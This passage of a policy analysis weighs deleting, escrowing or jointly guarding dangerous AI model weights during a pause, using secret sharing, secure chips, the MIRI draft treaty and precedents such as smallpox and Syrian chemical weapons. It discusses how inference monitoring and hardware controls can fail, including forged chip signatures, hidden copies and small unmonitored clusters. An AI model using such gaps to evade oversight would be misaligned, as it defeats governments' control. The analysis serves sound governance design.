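The usual way to divide a key is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line that starts at 7 and rises by 5 with each step. The three holders get the heights of the line after one, two and three steps, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start at any number. Real systems use enormous numbers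 and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. To require three holders instead of two, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

Requiring more holders to combine their parts of the key makes theft less likely, but makes it more likely that the key can't be used when needed. In the next table, a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each part, and each holder has a 10% chance of losing its part or refusing to use it.

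| Holders needed | Thief can recover the key | Rightful holders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

An arrangement between only the United States and China would match the second row, in which either country could block the other indefinitely. Adding neutral holders helps with both problems, but the figures are valid only if the holders fail independently. If all five kept their parts on the same kind of device, one flaw in it could expose every part.

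Escrow shares the main weakness of deletion, because nobody can prove that the escrowed copy is the only one. However, an owner that expects to get its model back has less reason to hide another copy. The owner also risks less if a rival cheats, as long as the other holders would release the key in time.

Dividing the decryption key among several holders protects a model only while nobody uses it. To run the model, the holders have to combine their parts and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer could then copy them. Escrow that allows research therefore needs hardware that can keep the weights secret from its operators.

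### Model locking and secure hardware

Model locking would build escrow into the chips that train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and encrypts any weights that leave the chip. Researchers could train and test the model on these chips, but nobody could move it elsewhere or release it without a key from an oversight body, which could divide the key among several governments.

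They point out that locking would not stop the developer from misusing the model on its own authorised chips. It would mainly prevent theft and unapproved release. Locking would also be less reliable in a late pause, because developers trained the dangerous models of 2026 on ordinary chips and unencrypted copies have already existed in many places. Locking such a model now would mean encrypting one copy and trusting the developer to have deleted the rest. A model locked from its first day of training would be much easier to control, and even to delete, since destroying every copy of the key would make the weights useless.

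Secure hardware can also protect a model that already exists. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing, which lets only a protected part of the chip read the weights. When Scher and Thiergart examined it in November 2024, it worked on only one chip at a time, too few for a frontier model, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Nvidia designed its later Blackwell chips to extend this protection to groups of chips, but physical attacks remain a concern.

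A stronger version would put the weights in a sealed module that destroys its keys if anyone tries to open it. Engineers still have to design and build this module. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready such measures were. "High" means no technical obstacles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The table lists these grades beside other estimates.

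| Measure | How ready it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security in general | Medium | Barnett and colleagues |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Barnett and colleagues |
| Chips that enforce or report rules on their use | Low | Barnett and colleagues |
| Model locking | 1 to 5 years of research | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Licences that let a chip do a set amount of work before renewal | Under a year, but easy to tamper with | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
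| Secure processor and sealed case added to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |

Most of these estimates date from 2024 or 2025, so some of the work could be finished by now, though there is some reason to doubt it. A report from early 2024 estimated that chip-based controls able to resist covert attacks by states would take two to five years. Well over a year later, researchers at Barnett's institute knew of no significant progress and still thought two to five more years was the best estimate. Barnett wrote in 2026 that such mechanisms still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

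Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors from both sides can stand in the room, count the drives and watch the only door, a locked-away model does not need special chips. A model in use still needs them unless each side trusts the people operating the computers.

### Existing models in the MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft treaty for a pause does not provide for escrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations but let owners keep running their existing models.

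The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit how far developers could improve models that predate it. Any further training of those models would count as post-training, with a cap of 10^23 operations, and runs above 10^22 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public, but can stop them from making large changes to those weights.

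The cap is tight by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek's V3 took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek turned a version of that model into R1 for about 5% of the original computing cost. If the number of operations was proportional to cost, that step took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1.5 times the cap. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, the same gain would fit under the cap within about five months. The draft therefore depends on its separate ban on research into better methods.

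No article requires anyone to hand over existing weights. A state would need the owner's permission to use a model it had not trained. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of new models trained under its supervision, so it would hold some weaker models but not the dangerous older ones.

That is reasonable for an early pause, which Scher and colleagues had in mind. They judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this judgement may be out of date. If so, a government would have to revise the draft before using it for a late pause.

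The withdrawal terms have the same limitation. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but the draft does not list weights among the things to surrender. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as letting each side shut down the other's chips, making chips that need regular approval from several countries, or placing data centres in third countries. All of these act on hardware, so a departing state that kept a few untracked chips and a drive holding the weights could still run its best model.

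### Who might hold a model jointly

The closest proposal to joint custody of weights is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), in which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The institution would naturally hold the models it built, but there seems to be no detailed plan for a joint body to take custody of models that competing companies had already trained.

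In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes some rules for a national version, in which the US government takes control of all AGI development. Before anyone in the project could use a new model, the technical staff would have to argue in writing, with evidence, that using it was safe. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would then have to approve it. The board could approve some uses and not others, and would vote again before giving the model access to more data, systems or computing power. Stopping would be much easier, since even a junior employee could briefly halt a training run.

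An international holder could use this asymmetry, letting any one government stop the model but requiring several to agree to start it. The holder might allow alignment research and searches for software flaws, for example, while forbidding work on weapons or better AI. Requiring more governments to approve each request would block more reasonable ones. If each government independently approved 80% of reasonable requests, two governments would both approve 64% of them, and five would all approve only 33%.

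Delay would be most harmful in an emergency. A government under cyberattack might need the model within hours, and the attacker might be the government with the veto. The MIRI draft is a partial precedent, because it would let the head of its technical body tighten some rules immediately, for 30 days, without a vote. Emergency power to start a dangerous model would be much riskier than power to restrict one, so states might agree in advance on a short list of defensive uses.

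Withdrawal is the hardest term to settle. If a state can take its weights when it leaves, the agreement fails when the others most need it. But a ban on taking them back may lead a state to refuse to hand them over, or to keep a secret copy. As a compromise, the agreement could require a long notice period before the weights are returned, which would give the others time to react but no way to prevent the model's use.

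Joint custody might still help to make a deal with China, because a pause would no longer keep China in second place if it shared use of the leading models. But more people, from more countries, would have access, which would raise the chance that one of them steals the weights or learns how to build a similar model.

### Monitoring any model that stays in use

If governments keep a dangerous model in use, they have to monitor inference. According to Scher and Thiergart, this monitoring is reliable only if inspectors know of every running copy and every copy is under the agreed oversight.

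In their view, the best way to meet the first condition is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from moving them. They also suggest encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them. More speculatively, a developer could run one small part of the model only at a monitored site, so that nobody could get an answer without contacting that site. This would work only if outsiders could not reproduce that part.

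The MIRI draft would not meet this condition for a model whose weights had escaped. It exempts clusters with computing power of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 1-terabyte model. Scher and colleagues say that the limit could be lowered to eight, but they count computing power, not memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 and holds 141 gigabytes, so eight of them could hold the same model. The limit is meant to prevent training, and it does that quite well, since 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training threshold.

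For copies they know about, inspectors can check which model is running. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key, and inspectors compare the result with the fingerprint of the approved model. Anyone who extracts the chip's key can forge the signature.

Checking what the model is doing is harder. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If 0.1% of the work was not as declared, a sample of 3,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of including some of it. But these checks would show only whether the developer described its work accurately. Someone could truthfully declare a biology question that was one small step towards a weapon.

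Automatic classifiers can look for such requests, as companies' own systems already do, but on a popular service they raise too many false alarms for inspectors to check. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Inspectors would have to find the 10 among about 100,000 false alarms. Restricting who may run the model makes monitoring much easier. If only 2,000 approved researchers used it, with 50 conversations each per day, there would be about 100 false alarms, which a small team could read.

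Classifiers can also be off for months without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's were on its human feedback platforms. An international inspectorate would have to check that the classifiers were on at every site, including sites whose operators might want them off.

Inspectors who read a model's conversations would learn business secrets, government plans and private details. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could read them instead and report only whether someone had broken the rules. This would work only if users could not fool the system and neither side had secretly altered it, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible. If monitoring proves inadequate, the MIRI draft requires owners to turn the chips off. Inspectors can verify this shutdown quite easily, but everyone then loses the benefits of the models.

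Barnett and colleagues describe a plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", for governments that act only after advanced AI has done substantial harm. It would begin with an emergency response, followed by global monitoring of chips, strict limits on training and a ban on research into better methods. Governments might also have to restrict the use and further training of existing models. The paper rates data-centre monitoring as highly ready, but gives a low rating to monitoring by software or by features built into chips. Shortly after such an emergency, officials could probably turn off chips more reliably than they could identify dangerous conversations with a model.

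### Choosing between them

| Option | Theft | Misuse | Verification by a rival | Safety research | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None if every copy is gone | None if every copy is gone | Not currently possible | Loses the model | Anyone who secretly keeps a copy |
| Escrow, model not in use | Low | None while locked | Covers only the copy in the vault | Waits until the holders agree | The key holders |
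| Escrow, approved research only | Depends on unproven hardware | Mainly by insiders | Possible at known sites | Keeps most of the benefit | The custodian and approved users |
| Joint international custody | More people with access | Low if several states must approve each use | Easier, since both sides are present | Keeps some, with delays | A few governments |
| Owner keeps it, with monitored use | Highest | Highest | Very difficult | Keeps all the benefit | The developer |

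The options can also be used in sequence. Researchers could study a dangerous model at one or two isolated sites for about the first year, while progress was fastest, and then put it in escrow under divided keys. This would bring much of the benefit that the example shows for deletion after a year, and governments could reverse it if they had made a mistake. It would be somewhat more hazardous than deletion because an encrypted copy would still exist. Hidden copies would be as much of a problem as they are after deletion.

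Deletion makes more sense for variants that nobody needs, such as safeguard-free versions left over from finished tests. Developers could delete those before or at the start of a pause, without waiting for a treaty or proving anything to a rival.

Strict custody risks concentrating power, which partly offsets its advantages. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the current path, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. The models held through a late pause would be weaker, but locking them away could still leave a few officials with abilities that nobody else had. Dividing the keys among several holders reduces this risk if their interests differ, but much less if one government appoints them all, or if the two strongest governments hold the keys and agree to use the model against everyone else.

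## Precedents for destroying or jointly guarding dangerous material

Governments have tried versions of most of these options on smallpox virus, chemical weapons, nuclear material, and algorithms that companies built with data they had no right to use. Model weights differ from the physical materials in several ways that affect inspection.

| | Smallpox virus | Chemical weapons | Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |
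|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs a specialised laboratory | Needs particular chemicals and a plant | Needs uranium and an enrichment plant | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
| Storing it | A sealed vial in a cold room | Tanks, shells and bunkers | A guarded vault | A portable drive |
| Traces left behind | Viral DNA | Residues in soil and containers | Radiation and enrichment waste | None, except in computer logs |
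| Using it | Needs no equipment once released | Needs a way to spread it | Needs a bomb design and parts | Needs AI chips for as long as it runs |

Only the last row clearly favours inspectors. Smallpox would spread by itself once someone released it, while a model needs chips to run. Governments that lost track of a model's weights could therefore still limit its use by counting chips, though this works much better against thousands of copies than against one.

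### Smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Its member states then had the remaining virus moved to two laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk. According to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), a WHO committee advised in 1986 that the virus be destroyed, and member states later set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying it.

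Both laboratories still have the smallpox virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) explains that in May 1999 member states let the laboratories keep it for research until 2002 at the latest. The member states extended that permission in 2002. In 2011 they reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed, but set no new date.

WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years. Its inspectors visited the CDC in spring 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026). But WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An inspection regime for AI could easily have similar gaps, and a gap of more than four years would outlast many proposed pauses.

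The most worrying failure happened outside the two authorised sites. On 1 July 2014 a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing a shared cold room near Washington when he found 12 cardboard boxes that were not his. They held 327 glass vials from about 1946 to 1964, six of which were labelled as containing smallpox virus. The scientist had used the room since 1992. FDA (2016) could not establish who made the vials or how they got there. The agency had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when the virus was supposed to go to the authorised sites, or in 2003, when new US rules on dangerous pathogens took effect.

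Tests showed that all six vials contained live virus, and one held a strain nobody had seen before, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). The CDC destroyed the vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

A government agency with every reason to comply did not know it had these vials, and nobody seems to have lied about them. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. It can search its servers automatically, which is much easier than opening every box in every cold room, but the search will not find a copy of a model on a drive in a cupboard.

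The arrangement is also encouraging, because two rival states have held smallpox virus for decades under common rules, and WHO must approve each research project that uses live virus. Each country controls its own stock, so this isn't joint custody. An equivalent for AI would let the United States and China each keep a dangerous model at one isolated site, with an outside body approving the research. That is less ambitious than dividing the keys, and probably easier to agree on. But neither country makes money from smallpox virus, while a frontier model may be its developer's main product.

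### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and requires its members to declare and destroy their stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction. OPCW (2023) puts the total at 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. This is probably the best precedent for large-scale verified destruction, though it took 26 years and four countries remain outside the convention.

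It also covers only what countries declared. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Other countries destroyed all the chemicals it declared, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But in 2017 the Syrian government attacked civilians with sarin again.

Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. They identified 26 problems with it, 19 of which were still unresolved in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW thought more than 100 others might have been involved.

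The search made little progress until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors visit suspected sites, question people who had worked on the programme and copy documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June, and by August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed since 2014. These details come from the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting.

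Even a cooperative government may be unable to account for all of its chemical weapons. During the search in Syria, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, who doubts there will ever be a "100-percent accurate declaration".

Model weights would be easier for a government to hide than chemical weapons were for Assad's. OPCW inspectors found traces of chemical agents in samples from buried barrels, but a drive that has been removed leaves nothing to sample. Incomplete destruction also achieves less with weights. Destroying 42 bombs leaves a government with 42 fewer to drop, but an owner who deletes 42 of 43 copies of a model keeps the same abilities and can replace the deleted copies in an afternoon.

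### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The plan barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape punishment for a violation.

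The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a close copy of an American design that spies had supplied.

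The dispute over which step should come first could easily recur in a late pause. A country with dangerous models would want to keep them until it trusted the inspections, and its rival would see this as being asked to stay behind until then. An early pause avoids this dispute because nobody has a dangerous model to give up yet. However, historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, so the 1946 talks may have failed more because of the politics of the time than because the bomb already existed.

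The authority Baruch proposed would also have had an easier task in one respect, because uranium comes from mines and needs large plants to enrich it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of chips, and an authority that controlled chips could restrict new models much more easily than existing weights.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990. Staff melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents before any outsider could check. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but did not publicly admit to the bombs until March 1993.

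The IAEA had to reconstruct what the country had made. Its inspectors examined years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared what went in with what came out. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kilograms of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. If the waste left after enrichment contains 299 kilograms, the enriched product should contain about 412 kilograms, and a declaration of 350 would leave 62 kilograms unexplained.

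Measurement error limits this method. In the same example, a 30-kilogram error in measuring the waste could hide more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The inspectors initially found apparent discrepancies, which they resolved using further records and unusually free access to sites and staff. In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the declaration was incomplete. It did not reach its broader conclusion that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

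Inspectors can't work out how many copies of a model's weights exist from the resources used to make them, because copying uses nothing up. But training uses up chip time. If a developer had 100,000 chips running for 90 days and its declared training runs account for only 70 of those days, inspectors can ask what the chips were doing for the other 20. That could reveal an undeclared frontier model, but it would probably miss a variant fine-tuned with a thousandth of the computation used to train the original model, since the records are unlikely to be that accurate.

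### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations use, at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The reserve can hold up to 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy from it if the country meets conditions the IAEA set in advance, including inspections. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

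An international body can therefore own sensitive material on the territory of a state that does not control its release. Setting the release conditions in advance also avoids negotiating them during a crisis. But the IAEA's board approved the uranium bank in December 2010 and the first uranium arrived in October 2019, and nine years would be too long to wait for a custodian in a late pause.

The bank is also a better precedent for sharing safe models than for guarding dangerous ones. Its uranium is not enriched enough for a bomb, and a reactor uses it up. A country that received a dangerous model's weights could use them indefinitely and pass on copies. Giving countries only the answers from a model running elsewhere would be more like supplying fuel, and a promise of reliable access might persuade some of them not to train their own. Even for uranium, it is hard to tell how well such a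 promise works, because countries have also been able to buy fuel commercially.

### Orders to delete algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models within 90 days and confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2022 the FTC imposed similar terms on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models and tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

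These orders are the closest precedent for deleting weights, since they concern software and cover products derived from the original data. A government could use similar wording to cover fine-tuned and distilled versions of a dangerous model. But the FTC relies mainly on companies' statements, records and fear of penalties, and does not try to count every copy.

That is usually adequate for the FTC, which aims to stop companies from profiting from their wrongdoing, because a hidden copy is of little use to a company that cannot sell it openly. Everalbum had already replaced its facial recognition model with one that it said used none of the customers' pictures. But a hidden copy of a dangerous model could still do all the harm that the deletion was meant to prevent.

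Written assurances have also failed. In 2015 Facebook learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz. Facebook demanded that the firm delete the data, and the firm certified that it had. In March 2018 Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. In 2019 the FTC ordered the firm to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, but the firm had already gone bankrupt.

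### Proving that a declaration is complete

In each of these cases, checking the declared items was much easier than showing that there were no others. WHO could watch the CDC destroy six vials, but it could not have known in 2013 that they existed. OPCW inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they found most of what they have found only after 12 years and a change of government.

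South Africa did best, largely because its enrichment plant had kept detailed records before anyone planned to show them to inspectors. Developers could similarly log every copy of a model's weights from the first day of training. This would help an honest developer find forgotten copies and make a false declaration harder to write, but it would not catch a thief who avoided the logging system. The logs would have to exist before the pause. For models already trained in 2026, inspectors would have to work with whatever records developers kept.

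An agreement should also make it easy to correct a declaration. The FDA reported the vials within hours of finding them. Syria regained its rights under the convention in July 2026, a month after it amended its declaration. If developers faced the same penalty for reporting a forgotten checkpoint six months into a pause as for hiding one, some would delete or keep the checkpoint without reporting it.

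### Keeping a sample for research

The debate over destroying the smallpox virus resembles the one over deleting dangerous models. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in 1994 a ten-member WHO committee unanimously decided that the danger of keeping the virus outweighed its research value. Other scientists objected that nobody could predict what future research might need.

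Research has since removed some of the reasons for keeping the virus. By 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought vaccine development no longer needed live virus, apart from projects already approved. The committee was divided about diagnostic tests. Most members still wanted live virus for developing antiviral drugs. US regulators had just approved the first one, but these members thought it would be prudent to have a second that worked differently.

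There is a good case for each of these projects, and smallpox vaccines proved useful against the related disease mpox in 2022. But this kind of research, like alignment research, has no natural end. In the earlier example, deleting the models after a year worked best, but most of the benefit would disappear if developers kept postponing the deletion, as WHO's members did.

Dividing the key to a model among several holders might help with this. If unlocking the model takes three of five holders, any three can prevent it from ever being unlocked by destroying their parts of the key, even if the other two object. By contrast, each of the two countries that hold smallpox can keep its stock for as long as it likes.

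WHO's members acknowledged in 2016 that people could recreate the smallpox virus with published information and common laboratory methods, and researchers had already made its relative horsepox from scratch. Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues had argued in 2014 that the possibility of recreating the virus made final destruction "problematic" and further research more necessary, according to The Scientist. That possibility also weakens the case for keeping the virus, since researchers could probably remake it if they needed it.

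Published training methods create the same difficulty for AI, but for now retraining a frontier model takes a cluster large enough that inspectors could look for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, which is enough for laboratory work but too little to fight a war. A single copy of an AI model has all the model's abilities, so an agreement on models would have to limit how many chips researchers could run them on, rather than the number of copies.

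### How far the analogies go

These four kinds of case are a small sample, and people tend to cite the ones that support their view. Someone who favours a treaty can cite the 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons destroyed, and a sceptic can cite Syria. The known failures may also be unrepresentative, because successful concealment goes undetected. For example, if another box of smallpox vials remains undiscovered, the record on smallpox is worse than it looks.

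A forgotten vial of smallpox is more dangerous now than in 1980 because most people alive today have never been vaccinated against it, whereas a forgotten model would probably become less dangerous over time, at least for hacking. Unlike a stored virus, though, a model could write software or do research for whoever finds it.

All these efforts began after the dangerous material already existed, so they don't show how much easier it would have been to act earlier. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a rare case of banning a weapon before armies had used it widely. There were no large stockpiles to find, but armies also had little use for these lasers, whereas governments and companies strongly want more capable AI.
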